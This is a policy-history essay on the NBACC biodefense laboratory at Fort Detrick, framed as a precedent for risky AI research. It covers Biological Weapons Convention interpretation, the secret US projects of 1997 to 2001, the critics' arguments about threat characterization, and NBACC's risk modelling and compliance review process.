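# The NBACC biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick as a precedent for risky AI research

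## What the weapons ban allows, and the secret tests before NBACC

The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) is a US Department of Homeland Security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its staff try to learn which biological agents an attacker could use and how much harm those agents would do. They call this work threat characterization, and they do part of it in secret. Some AI developers now do something similar when they build dangerous capabilities or behaviour into models to examine them. Biologists were arguing two decades earlier about whether this kind of research was wise, so people concerned with AI might study the laboratory.

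### Defence and the knowledge of offence

The reasoning behind NBACC goes back to the Second World War. In 1940 American health officials and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service thought germs were useful to saboteurs but not for much else. The Army's Surgeon General still wanted countermeasures, and the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee to survey the subject. Okutani (2007) recounts in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* that the committee concluded in February 1942 that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible". The committee also held that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense", and that investigation had to supply whatever knowledge experience did not. The British representative, Paul Fildes, reported his government's stronger view that offensive studies were worthless until they reached "complete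 realism".

Okutani finds a leap in this logic. Once the planners had accepted that biological warfare was probable, they stopped estimating how likely any particular enemy was to wage it, and asked instead what an attack would do and whether the technology allowed it. Having little intelligence on Germany or Japan, they assumed that the enemy had already done whatever American and British scientists could do. According to an estimate of January 1944, it was "safe to assume" that the Germans were much further along with anthrax and with bombs to spread it. Germany turned out to have no such programme. Japan did have one, but Okutani thinks its methods, which included dropping plague-infested fleas, differed from those the planners had assumed. Analysts now call this mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary would approach a technical problem as the analyst would.

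None of this refutes the committee's premise, since a defender needs to know something about the attack, but how much is a separate question. During the war, the American programme developed and produced one successful vaccine, against the cattle disease rinderpest, through a joint project with Canada. The researchers had solved the main problems of defence before anyone asked to look at rinderpest as a weapon. With other agents, the offensive work came before the defensive work or alongside it, and it continued for a quarter of a century. By 1969 the United States had an arsenal, the results of hundreds of tests and, on Okutani's account, few usable medical defences. Only the vaccines against anthrax and tularemia were considered both safe and effective.

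### Article I and its two readings

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), signed by Henry Kissinger, confined American programmes to research and development for defensive purposes such as immunization. But it did not rule out research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". The policy thus kept the 1942 premise that defence requires some offensive research, and Kissinger did not specify which studies would count as necessary.

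Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans developing, producing and keeping biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. A British draft of 1969 would also have banned research aimed at producing such weapons. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar and later one of NBACC's chief critics, records in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that the American and Soviet drafters removed the word "research". In Article I, the treaty's parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain the items it lists in two paragraphs.

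The opening paragraph, the agents clause, covers microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Legality depends on purpose, so a vaccine laboratory may lawfully hold a small culture of an organism but not a large stock of it. This wording lets the treaty cover newly discovered or engineered agents, but outsiders cannot see the purpose on which compliance depends. In 1970, Leitenberg had tried to find characteristics that separate offensive from defensive research. He concluded that this was perhaps possible, but that the judgment rested largely on what one already knew or suspected about the national programme behind the work. He conceded that this circularity "significantly undercut its value".

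The other paragraph, the weapons clause, covers weapons, related equipment and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for any other hostile purpose. It has no exemption for peaceful purposes, so critics read it as unconditional. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, bases this reading on the word "designed", which he takes to refer to how an object is engineered, not to what its owner plans to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, argued for the same reading on practical grounds, because if defensive purposes excused delivery devices, every country could build the components of a complete weapon in the name of defence.

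American officials read the clause more loosely, as allowing defensive research on munitions as well as microbes. The US criminal statute on biological weapons, in force since 1990, is also more permissive, because it exempts delivery systems for peaceful purposes and Article I does not. The critics' reading seems to fit the treaty's wording better, since the drafters wrote an exemption into one paragraph and left it out of the next. But their reading leaves open when a partial model becomes a weapon.

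Federal agencies needed clearer guidance than the treaty gave. In *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department memorandum of December 1975, Ingersoll noted that the treaty allowed work for peaceful purposes without spelling them out, and proposed an agreed list of permitted activities. Types and quantities of agents would still be judged case by case. President Ford approved, and on 23 December his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, sent the list to the agencies. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), Tucker summarizes what the Scowcroft memorandum allowed as "vulnerability studies" and work on such things as masks, filters, detectors and decontamination. Tucker stresses that it gave no authority to create new pathogens or new ways of turning them into weapons. That is partly an argument from silence, since the memorandum offered its items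 as examples of protective activity, but all the examples are recognizably defensive and none is similar to a bomb.

The treaty provided no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send one another yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, which they extended in 1991. Governments were to report their high-containment laboratories, biodefense programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and relevant legislation. Enemark describes the declarations as few and generally poor. They were still the main regular evidence a state could offer about its purposes, which determine how the agents clause applies.

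### The open Army programme

For roughly two decades, the purposes of the Army's defensive research were fairly easy to judge. According to the U.S. Army's *Final Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (1989), the Biological Defense Research Program developed no weapons, "even defensive ones", and did not try to create new pathogens for any use. All the work was unclassified, although the Army could classify results that exposed American weaknesses. Congress received annual reports. More than a hundred outside sites, some of them abroad, took part.

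The programme also had a rule, quoted by Okutani, that developing a more virulent strain of a pathogen was "specifically prohibited under any circumstance". When Army scientists genetically engineered pathogens, they aimed to make a weaker strain that was safer to handle or suitable for a vaccine. They usually assessed a threat while developing a treatment for it, and seldom just to see how vulnerable the country was. Foreign scientists worked at Fort Detrick, and its researchers' publications rose from a few dozen a year to about a hundred in the 1980s. In 1989 the commander of the Army's infectious disease institute there, Colonel David Huxsoll, said it would be "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms merely to test therapies.

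Critics of this restraint thought the programme was unprepared for what biotechnology was making possible. They had a case, because the Soviet Union had signed the treaty and then, in 1973, founded Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug enterprise that hid a vast weapons programme. American openness did not persuade everyone, either. Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe a word of Nixon's announcement. Okutani finds it unclear from the public record whether the Soviet investment in new weapons outran the modest American investment in new treatments.

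In the 1990s defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's programme came to light, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted biological attacks. American officials realized how little they knew about weapons the United States had abandoned a generation earlier. Parts of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies secretly set out to learn more by building.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

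Miller, Engelberg and Broad disclosed three such projects in "U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits" (*New York Times*, 4 September 2001).

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began Clear Vision in 1997 after reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs. The agency wanted to know how well the device worked. When its spies failed to obtain one, it had a replica made, and the contractor Battelle tested it with harmless substitutes for the germs. Intelligence officials said the replica had no fuse and could not have served as a weapon. CIA lawyers held that the defensive intent made the project lawful, and officials from several departments agreed in a review led by a White House lawyer. After the tests ended in 2000, officials argued again about whether the project was legal, and this time they did not settle the question. One official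 said "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb", and a State Department official maintained that the weapons clause forbade even a partial model.

Clear Vision is the hardest of the projects to reconcile with Article I. The missing fuse helps the government's case somewhat, but the replica was meant to reproduce the features that made the original a weapon. Rosenberg (2003) raises a practical objection in *Defending Against Biodefence*, doubting that the results could have changed the response to a real attack, since planners should assume the worst anyway.

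In Project Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon unit, built a small plant in the Nevada desert to find out whether a terrorist could assemble an anthrax factory from goods on the open market without any government noticing. The plant made only harmless simulants. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, adds that the agency apparently also wanted to learn whether such plants give off signs by which intelligence services could recognize them, a clearly defensive aim. The agents clause clearly allows the harmless product. Enemark is more troubled by the word "equipment" in the weapons clause, since the Americans had put together everything except the pathogen, and he calls the project's legality "at best questionable". But his own test of design seems to favor the project, because commercial production equipment has peaceful uses that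 a germ bomb lacks.

The third plan involved an actual organism. In 1997 Russian scientists published an account of a genetically modified anthrax strain that overcame Russia's vaccine, at least in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its troops with a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against the new strain. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but never sent one. The CIA drew up plans to recreate the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report of anyone turning it into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan as part of Project Jefferson, a broader effort to track the dangers of germ weapons.

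Jefferson falls under the agents clause, and the government had a comparatively good case for it because soldiers were receiving the vaccine, the strain was already in the scientific literature, and the plan called for a gram or less. Enemark thinks it was the closest of the three to being permissible, but he is uneasy about any military effort to make vaccine-resistant anthrax, whatever the stated purpose. He also writes as though the strain already existed. But according to Brugger, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said on the day of the *Times* report that the department had not yet produced it and would wait for legal reviews and congressional briefings.

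According to RFE/RL (2001), the White House called the whole effort purely defensive and in full accord with the treaty. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called that reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Both sides can cite Leonard. He is strict about delivery devices in Enemark's account, but he told Miller and colleagues that work on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics. He objected to the secrecy of the research, which, as they described it, he considered "foolish, but not illegal".

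The Pentagon did not report its germ factory even to the White House, officials told the *Times*, and nobody briefed President Clinton on the programmes. Lawyers had examined individual projects, but no one had the job of considering how a model bomb, a germ factory and a more potent anthrax would look together. Some officials admitted that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same.

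### Undeclared work and the anthrax letters

None of the three projects appeared in the yearly American declarations. Tucker judges that this omission damaged US credibility more broadly than any single experiment could, because the United States had long held up its declarations as the standard for others. He reads the official justification as implying that only Defense Department work needed declaring, but Bacchus and Jefferson were both Defense Department projects. Rosenberg's better-fitting explanation is that officials apparently assumed the declarations covered only the official biodefense programme. On that assumption, any government could avoid declaring its most sensitive studies by moving them to an office outside that programme.

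The omission also removed the best evidence of good intent. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) observed that month that other states would generally have found a routine declaration of the location and general nature of such work reassuring, whereas the same facts in a press leak could strengthen those who wanted provocative programmes of their own. A European official similarly complained to Brugger that others would now find it easier to pass off their work as legitimate biodefense. Critics of NBACC soon developed this worry into the argument that the laboratory created a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look offensive to its rivals.

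The disclosures came after the United States had rejected a protocol to the treaty in July 2001. Negotiators had spent six years on the protocol, which would have made declarations compulsory and opened the declared sites to inspection. Officials told the *Times* that the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection, and opponents of the draft feared that inspections would show adversaries where the country was weakest. Clarke, asked whether the projects and the rejection were connected, answered "Absolutely not", but then said that the protocol would make biodefense very hard to do, which is close to the officials' explanation. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the United States also claimed the protocol could not deal with the growing threat from hostile states and terrorists.

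The attacks of 11 September came a week after the *Times* report, and the diplomatic quarrel largely dropped out of public view. Within another month, somebody had mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that the letters killed five people and infected 18 others. They also disrupted all three branches of the federal government, and tens of thousands of people took antibiotics as a precaution. Years later, the FBI built a case against Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick.

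According to Tucker, federal spending on civilian biodefense was $414 million at the time of the anthrax letters, and the administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. Officials wanted to be able to trace the source of an attack and to know what the next attacker might do. In 2003, the Department of Homeland Security presented its plan for NBACC, with one centre for forensic analysis and another for threat characterization.

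## The plans for NBACC and the objections to them, 2002–2006

The Bush administration quietly created NBACC a few months after the anthrax letters, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *The Secretive Fight Against Bioterror*, a reprint of a July 2006 Washington Post report. Homeland Security officials told Congress in 2003 that the centre would have four parts, in 2004 three, and in 2005 two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). The two that remained were the forensic centre and the Biological Threat Characterization Center. Nearly all the controversy concerned the work of the second, whose staff would run experiments to fill gaps in what the government knew about biological threats.

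On 21 April 2004 President Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), which set national policy on biodefense. According to Tucker, the directive required the Department of Homeland Security to assess new biological threats every two years and to compare the country's defences with its vulnerabilities every four. The public summary also included a commitment to "Red Teaming", a Cold War term for playing the enemy. Tucker points out that in biodefense this could mean anything from writing scenarios to making and testing new pathogens in a laboratory.

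A more detailed account was already public. On 9 February 2004 Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, NBACC's deputy director, had spoken at a Defense Department workshop on pest management in Florida. On his slides he listed 16 subjects for the threat characterization centre, including genetic engineering, aerosol dynamics, novel packaging, novel delivery and red teaming. He summed up its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". According to Okutani, officials originally meant to classify all the work. Anyone could download the slides until the link stopped working in about April, but by then the centre's critics had seen them.

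### "Biodefense crossing the line"

Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) published their objections that May in *Biodefense crossing the line*, in a journal issue dated the previous September. Officials could not easily dismiss the three men. James Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC. Richard Spertzel had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick and for the United Nations commission that investigated Iraq's weapons, so he knew both American biodefense and how hard it is to judge a foreign laboratory's real purpose. Milton Leitenberg had published a long article in 2003 on how to distinguish offensive from defensive research.

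Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, restates their four claims. They said that the planned activities, taken together, might amount to developing weapons "in the guise of threat assessment", and that some other states would very likely see them that way. They also said that American intelligence agencies would call a foreign programme of this kind and size offensive, and that other countries would start similar work in response.

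The claim about American intelligence has the best support. In 2005 the State Department judged that China kept parts of an offensive programme. Enemark points out that the department's report highlighted Chinese military scientists' published studies of aerosols and the stability of bacteria, two subjects also on Korch's list. Leitenberg says that people in the administration privately agreed with the claim, but names none of them.

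It is harder to say whether the plans amounted to "development". Leitenberg told Goodman (2004), in *Biodefense cost and consequence*, that the word has no formal definition. He personally thought that detailed computer modelling of attacks and of production had already "crossed the line". This seems too strict, since Article I covers agents and weapons and its drafters took out the word "research". Even Enemark, a critic of the programme, accepts that simulating a smallpox release on a computer breaks no international law. The critics had a stronger case against modifying, packaging and dispersing, which could involve real agents and perhaps devices. But the verbs on the slide do not specify the experiments, and Leitenberg admitted that he did not know what the words stood for.

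Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told Goodman that the worries were overblown. He said the Soviets had made industrial quantities of anthrax for use as a weapon, whereas Americans were training people to make countermeasures. The difference in quantity matters under the treaty. But Fauci was defending work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, while the critics objected to studying how an attacker would package and spread an agent.

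The department then made matters worse by writing, in its environmental impact statement for NBACC and again in a budget document, that the treaty prohibits "offensive biological weapons". Article I does not contain the word "offensive", and Leitenberg took the phrase to imply that "defensive" biological weapons were legal. The department also promised that all the work would be defensive and would comply with the treaty, so the wording alone might have been careless. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, had objected to it when the statement was still a draft, citing the Army's stricter environmental statement of 1989. The department kept the word and answered that the 1989 document "has been superseded", though replacing that document could not change the treaty.

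### How large was the threat?

Leitenberg also thought that officials had greatly exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism. By his account, official estimates of the number of countries with offensive programmes had fallen by a quarter to a third from a peak of 13 in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had spent four years trying to make biological weapons without obtaining a virulent strain. Al-Qaeda seemed not to have begun laboratory work when American forces occupied much of Afghanistan. Meanwhile, Congress had appropriated almost $30 billion in four years.

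In a later chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg distinguishes threat assessments from vulnerability assessments. A vulnerability assessment estimates what an attack by a competent enemy would do, while a threat assessment also has to establish that such an enemy exists. He argues that the government had assessed only vulnerability, much as the planners of 1942 had. He also quotes a 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, said that the group learned of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying about how easy they were to make. The message is direct evidence that a defender's alarm can interest an attacker, though it is only one message and concerns public warnings, not laboratory research.

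### Tucker's arguments and the replies

Tucker's October 2004 article is the most systematic case against the NBACC plan. Like Leitenberg, he begins with the terrorists' abilities, arguing that the administration credited them with advanced skills they lacked and were unlikely to acquire soon. Al-Qaeda's known efforts were crude and limited to standard agents, and no state had ever given terrorists a finished biological weapon. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright went further and put the current likelihood of terrorists engineering a virus at zero, although he made an exception for antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

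Defenders of the plans could reply that new vaccines take years to develop, so planners have to consider future attackers. *In the valley of the shadow of death* (Brent, 2005) argued that biological capability had been growing for decades, roughly as fast as computer chips had improved, and that the United States faced a "large and growing threat of catastrophic biological attack". The attacker could also be a state, since the Soviet Union had already done extensive work on engineered pathogens.

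Tucker's forecast that sophisticated bioterrorism was years away has held up better than the official alarm, but his explanation may be wrong. Participants at a 2026 workshop of the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks, and the technical barriers seemed low to them (CGSR 2026). If they are right, something other than a lack of skill has been holding attackers back, and nobody knows how long it will continue to do so.

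Tucker also argues that even a capable enemy may not do what American scientists expect. Because those scientists may be mirror-imaging, or assuming that an enemy thinks as they do, he considers studies of hypothetical pathogens a poor basis for designing countermeasures. Enemark adds that an attacker could choose among so many modifications that it makes little sense to prepare a specific defence against each. Defence planners could keep imagining new threats indefinitely, and the United States would be in an arms race with itself.

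The history of the American programme supports them. Okutani describes a government committee that reconsidered biological warfare in 1949. Its members again supposed that the United States might be behind and reasoned from what was scientifically possible, not from what any enemy was known to have. They mainly recommended better medical and civil defences, but a year later the military decided to build biological weapons.

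Experiments could correct some of these errors. If a feared modification turns out not to work, officials can stop worrying about it and spend the money elsewhere. But whoever chooses which modifications to test can only guess at what an enemy would try. The objection is therefore stronger for experiments on invented threats than for experiments on a pathogen that another country has actually made.

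Tucker's central argument is that biodefense research can create a security dilemma, and he credits Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, with discussing this earlier. Suppose the United States modifies a pathogen to test whether a vaccine still works against it. A rival cannot observe the purpose, so it responds to the capability. Fearing an American breakthrough, it starts similar research, which may begin as defence but acquire a momentum of its own. Secrecy makes each step more likely. Even vaccines can cause alarm. Enemark recalls that before the 1991 Gulf War the American military grew worried about Iraqi anthrax partly because captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against it.

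There is some evidence that other countries imitated American biodefense. Leitenberg reports that the number of national biodefense programmes rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007, and the Post found that India, China and Cuba, among others, had begun building high-security laboratories. But these countries may have had other reasons. Alan Pearson, a biologist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told the Post that the laboratories had become "a status symbol", and the anthrax letters probably frightened other governments too. Other countries may well have copied the United States, but nobody has shown that this led to an arms race, and by Leitenberg's own figures the estimated number of offensive programmes was falling. Restraint does not always reassure a rival either, as the Soviet reaction to Nixon's announcement showed.

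Tucker considered leaks the most serious risk. He thought a trusted insider was a more likely culprit than a burglar, and could carry a culture out of the building in a small vial. Background checks would help, but they had not stopped Aldrich Ames at the CIA or Robert Hanssen at the FBI from spying. By June 2004 more than 11,000 people had permission to work with the pathogens and toxins that most worried the government.

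Tucker's warning gained strong support in 2008, when the FBI named Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. Leitenberg notes that W. Seth Carus, who defended threat characterization, had himself found that insiders carried out most thefts of pathogens. But Ivins worked at a long-established laboratory, and the letters contained a common strain. His case is a reason to limit how many people handle dangerous pathogens for any purpose, including vaccine research, though it does not bear specifically on making new pathogens.

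Peter Gilligan, a medical school professor who had helped with American biodefense planning, told Goodman that the strain in the letters killed almost half the people who developed inhalation anthrax, even though nobody had enhanced it. He was therefore very uncomfortable with the idea of making such organisms worse. Tighter security is the usual answer to the insider problem, but it can aggravate the security dilemma. Tucker observes that the security rules adopted after 2001 made American biodefense harder for outsiders to see into.

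### The case for threat characterization

Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, gave the main scholarly defence of the programme. They argued that intelligence on biological weapons is often unclear or late. They also expected the range of conceivable threats to expand drastically, because advances in the life sciences could improve the weapons of states and smaller groups might try crude but effective methods. The government could not prepare for every threat, so Petro and Carus wanted it to use experimental data to decide which ones were real.

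This is a good answer to anyone who thinks giving up the experiments would be the cautious choice. Officials would still buy vaccines and drugs, but with less idea of which ones they needed. Leitenberg's complaint that the government was spending billions without analysing the threat also supports the defenders' case somewhat. But he wanted better evidence about enemies, while the defenders were proposing better evidence about agents, which could show that an agent would be deadly but not that anyone was making it.

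The Congressional Research Service quotes Petro and Carus acknowledging that such research would "likely require strict administrative guidelines and procedures" to remain legal. Okutani also cites them on the risks of publishing certain results. Those risks are the best argument for some secrecy, because a study that finds a weakness in the country's defences is useful to an attacker until somebody fixes it.

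### Parker's rule

Goodman asked Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the department's office for science-based threat analysis, what "modify" meant on Korch's list. Parker replied that NBACC would not intentionally make organisms more harmful "to do what-if type studies". But he said that if validated information, secret or published, indicated that somebody else might have done so and that American defences might be vulnerable, NBACC might have to test whether the threat was feasible and whether the countermeasures worked. He did not expect this to be one of NBACC's major concerns.

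The rule removed much of the disagreement. It would have permitted Project Jefferson's plan to test a vaccine against a published Russian strain, but ruled out work on pathogens that analysts had only imagined. Tucker accepted nearly the same exception. He would have allowed tests of standard drugs and vaccines against engineered pathogens that other countries had already developed, if the president authorized each study after several agencies had reviewed it.

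Enemark makes a similar distinction in law. He can see a protective purpose in studying a threat that others have already described, but he argues that creating a novel agent must presumptively violate Article I, because without evidence of a threat there is nothing to protect against. He illustrates the distinction with work at Saint Louis University, where government-sponsored scientists in 2003 repeated an Australian experiment that had made mousepox more dangerous, and found a combination of drugs that worked against the altered virus in mice. They later altered cowpox in the same way, and cowpox, unlike mousepox, infects people.

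The treaty does not quite say this, since a government could argue that a probable future threat is justification enough. But Enemark is right that the government needs a justification and not just a good motive. Officials told the Post that compliance depended on intent, and David Fidler, an expert on the treaty at Indiana University, answered that this "does not reflect what the treaty actually says". The distinction matters in practice because outsiders can examine the evidence for a threat, if they are allowed to see it, but not a motive.

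Parker's rule was still open to dispute. He did not say who would validate the information, and requiring only that somebody "may have" enhanced a pathogen set a low standard. Leitenberg cited the administration's false claim that Iraq had mobile germ factories as an example of how badly such judgments can go. Published research also counted, so a civilian experiment with no hostile purpose might have been enough to justify repeating it. Parker spoke only of making organisms more harmful, while Leitenberg and his colleagues were at least as worried about storing, packaging and dispersing them.

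Parker had stated the rule in an interview, so it was also unclear how firmly it bound anyone. A few months earlier Penrose Albright, an assistant secretary of the department, had said that several agencies were thinking through possible genetic modifications "so we can get ahead of the emerging threat". He may have meant only paper studies, but a foreign government could not have known whether he did.

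### Remedies, and a closed building

Tucker thought the most effective remedy was for the president to publicly renounce creating more harmful pathogens for threat assessment and to urge other countries to do the same. If mirror-imaging made such studies unreliable, the United States would lose little by giving them up. He also proposed that scientists sign a code of conduct and that the law protect anyone who reported a violation. Instead of creating pathogens, researchers could develop treatments that work against many agents, and the government could build the capacity to produce a drug soon after a new pathogen appeared. Enemark thought developing broad treatments was sensible but not very different from ordinary research.

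Tucker also wanted the yearly BWC declarations to list every biodefense project, including classified ones, without the sensitive technical details. He proposed that American scientists do some of the work jointly with allies and, if Russia opened its military laboratories, with Russians. An interagency board would check that all threat assessment complied with the treaty, because a department's own lawyers might feel pressure to find loopholes. The intelligence committees in Congress would receive detailed reports. Tucker conceded that officials acting in bad faith could defeat such checks, and cited the Justice Department memorandum that had argued the president could disregard the laws against torture.

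These measures targeted the government's own programme. In *The Protective Oversight of Biotechnology*, Steinbruner and Okutani (2004) were more concerned with ordinary science, because Australian researchers had accidentally made mousepox lethal while looking for alternatives to toxic pesticides. They considered standards of prudence within the research community the most important line of defence. Such standards would cover dangers that a presidential renunciation would miss, but they might not reach secret work. The federal advisory board on dual-use research that the administration announced in 2004 had no authority over classified projects.

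Construction at Fort Detrick began in June 2006. At the groundbreaking, Deputy Secretary of Homeland Security Michael Jackson said that the "threat picture is ever-changing" and that the country needed a lasting capability to deal with it (Department of Homeland Security, 2006). The Post's report a month later suggested that Tucker's ideas had little influence. Officials planned to run the entire 160,000-square-foot building as a restricted space for highly classified information. Bernard Courtney, NBACC's scientific director, said there was no need to show attackers "the holes in our defense".

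Courtney also repeated the substance of Parker's rule, saying he would study a threat only if he had credible information about it. Albright, who had left the department, was less careful. He told the Post that "we are going to make biowarfare pathogens at NBACC" to study them. The two statements are compatible, since NBACC could wait for credible information and then make the pathogen, but a suspicious government would remember Albright's.

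By this time the critics included people who took bioterrorism seriously. Tara O'Toole, founder of a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, had called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet, and Leitenberg regarded her as a leading alarmist. Yet she described the philosophy behind NBACC as "Our intent is good, so we can do whatever we want". Gerald Epstein, a former White House science adviser, accepted that some secrecy was necessary but said that classifying the whole laboratory by default "seems like overkill".

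According to the Congressional Research Service, NBACC was being built so that the whole building could be certified for classified work, but the Department of Homeland Security had not decided how much of the research would be secret. The department expected more than 95 per cent of an eventual staff of about 120 to need top-secret clearances. It rejected calls for independent outside oversight and said that its own review boards, with occasional help from small panels of scientists who held clearances, would keep the work within the Biological Weapons Convention.

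## How NBACC's work was reviewed and what the centre did, 2005–2026

While the Fort Detrick laboratory was being built, the threat characterization centre funded experiments at government and private laboratories elsewhere. In 2007 Okutani interviewed officials and consultants about how they chose those experiments and who checked them. The programme they described was more orderly than critics had inferred from Korch's slides, although outsiders still had to trust much of their account.

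### From a risk model to an experiment

Battelle, the contractor that had tested the CIA's replica bomb, prepared the government's first bioterrorism risk assessment in nine months, and the department sent it to the White House on 31 January 2006. The assessment ranked 28 human pathogens using probabilistic risk assessment. The analysts broke an attack down into 17 elements, such as the choice of agent and target and the attackers' ability to produce and spread the agent. They estimated probabilities, modelled how many people would fall ill or die, and gave each pathogen a broad range of risk. About six reportedly had a much higher risk than the rest.

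Because the intelligence about terrorists was shaky, the analysts ran the model twice, once using that intelligence and once assuming that terrorists could obtain every agent. They could also change one input at a time to see how it affected a pathogen's ranking. Some accepted facts about familiar pathogens turned out to have no published evidence to support them.

NBACC drew its research questions from these gaps. If the open literature did not answer a question, the staff invited proposals for an experiment. An internal panel assessed whether the work would fill the gap, and outside scientists judged its merit. According to Okutani, NBACC ran 35 to 50 projects each year, and spent the vast majority of its budget on traditional agents and a small amount of time on enhanced and emerging ones.

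The 2006 assessment included one enhanced agent, a bacterium resistant to several drugs, and there was evidence that somebody had already created such a strain. That fits Parker's rule that NBACC should respond only to validated information. But the department planned to add more enhanced agents to later assessments, including some that a laboratory might one day build from scratch. An imaginary pathogen can be put into a computer model without anyone making it, but NBACC's experiments existed to replace guesses in the model with data, and a model full of imaginary pathogens would contain many guesses.

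The method had a serious weakness. Engineers had developed it largely for mechanical systems, but terrorists, unlike machines, can study a country's defences and choose their attacks accordingly. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, pressed this objection in its 2008 review of the assessment.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people and an attack with agent B would kill 800, and experts put the chance that attackers choose A at 60 per cent. The expected toll of an attack is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 800, or 920 deaths. A new vaccine then cuts deaths from an attack with A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 380, and the vaccine seems to save 540 lives. But attackers who want the most deaths and know about the vaccine would have used A before and will use B now, so the toll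 falls only from 1,000 to 800.

The committee advised the department not to rely on the assessment in its existing form. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a January 2007 directive from President Bush had meanwhile required the department to produce a broader assessment by July 2008 that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

Okutani also suggested modelling the terrorists with game theory, which treats an opponent as someone who makes choices. She noted that the department had not checked its model against real cases such as Aum Shinrikyo or the Rajneesh cult. She doubted that anyone understood epidemics well enough to benefit from the increasingly precise lethal doses the model was said to need, which only more experiments could provide. She could not establish how officials decided which of the many conceivable enhancements deserved study,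 the decision that had most worried the critics.

### The compliance review

On 26 August 2005 Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued a directive on compliance with arms control agreements. It required staff to assess every relevant project before anyone approved its funding, and again if the project changed significantly or raised a concern. The directive also applied to universities and contractors working directly for the department.

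A project leader first wrote a summary of the work, explaining its rationale and whether it was based on any specific intelligence or published information. The leader then answered a checklist of 22 questions. Seven came from a draft list of worrying kinds of dual-use research by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory body. These covered, for instance, whether the project was intended to make an agent more harmful, to help it resist treatment or to create a new one. Of the other 15, two dealt with the agents, two with intent under Article I, four with facilities and equipment, and seven with the project's purpose.

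A compliance office, separate from the research managers, examined the answers. Its assessors included microbiologists, economists and intelligence analysts, and lawyers reviewed the same papers. They looked for possible violations and also for anything that might merely look like one to outsiders. The office then put each project into one of three categories:

| Category | Projects | What the review group received |
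|---|---|---|
| 1 | No compliance concern and no dual-use issue | A short written summary |
| 2 | Might look worrying, for example because the work concerns production, dissemination or a critical weakness, but matches none of the board's seven criteria | A summary and a briefing |
| 3 | Matches one of the seven criteria, or involves agents, quantities or equipment that could raise questions about intent | A briefing by the programme manager and compliance officer, with members' signatures required |

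The Compliance Review Group made the final decision in most cases. The deputy secretary chaired it, and the other members were the department's general counsel and its under secretaries for science and for policy. If they disagreed, the secretary decided.

Two hypothetical projects illustrate how the sorting would probably have worked. The first would measure how long an ordinary strain of a known pathogen stays infectious in a hospital room, so that officials know when it is safe to reopen the ward. The project leader has to report that the work involves a dangerous agent and a high-containment laboratory. But nobody plans to change the agent, and the results would mainly help with cleanup. The project would probably go into Category 1, or Category 2 if it also covered how the agent spreads.

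The second project is meant to test whether a stockpiled drug still works against a resistant strain that another country has reportedly made. If an ally can supply a sample, the project probably belongs in Category 2, because it exposes a possible weakness in American defences. If the scientists have to recreate the strain, the project goes into Category 3, because they would be deliberately making an agent resistant to treatment, which is one of the seven criteria. The purpose is the same in both cases, so the category depends on whether the scientists make something dangerous.

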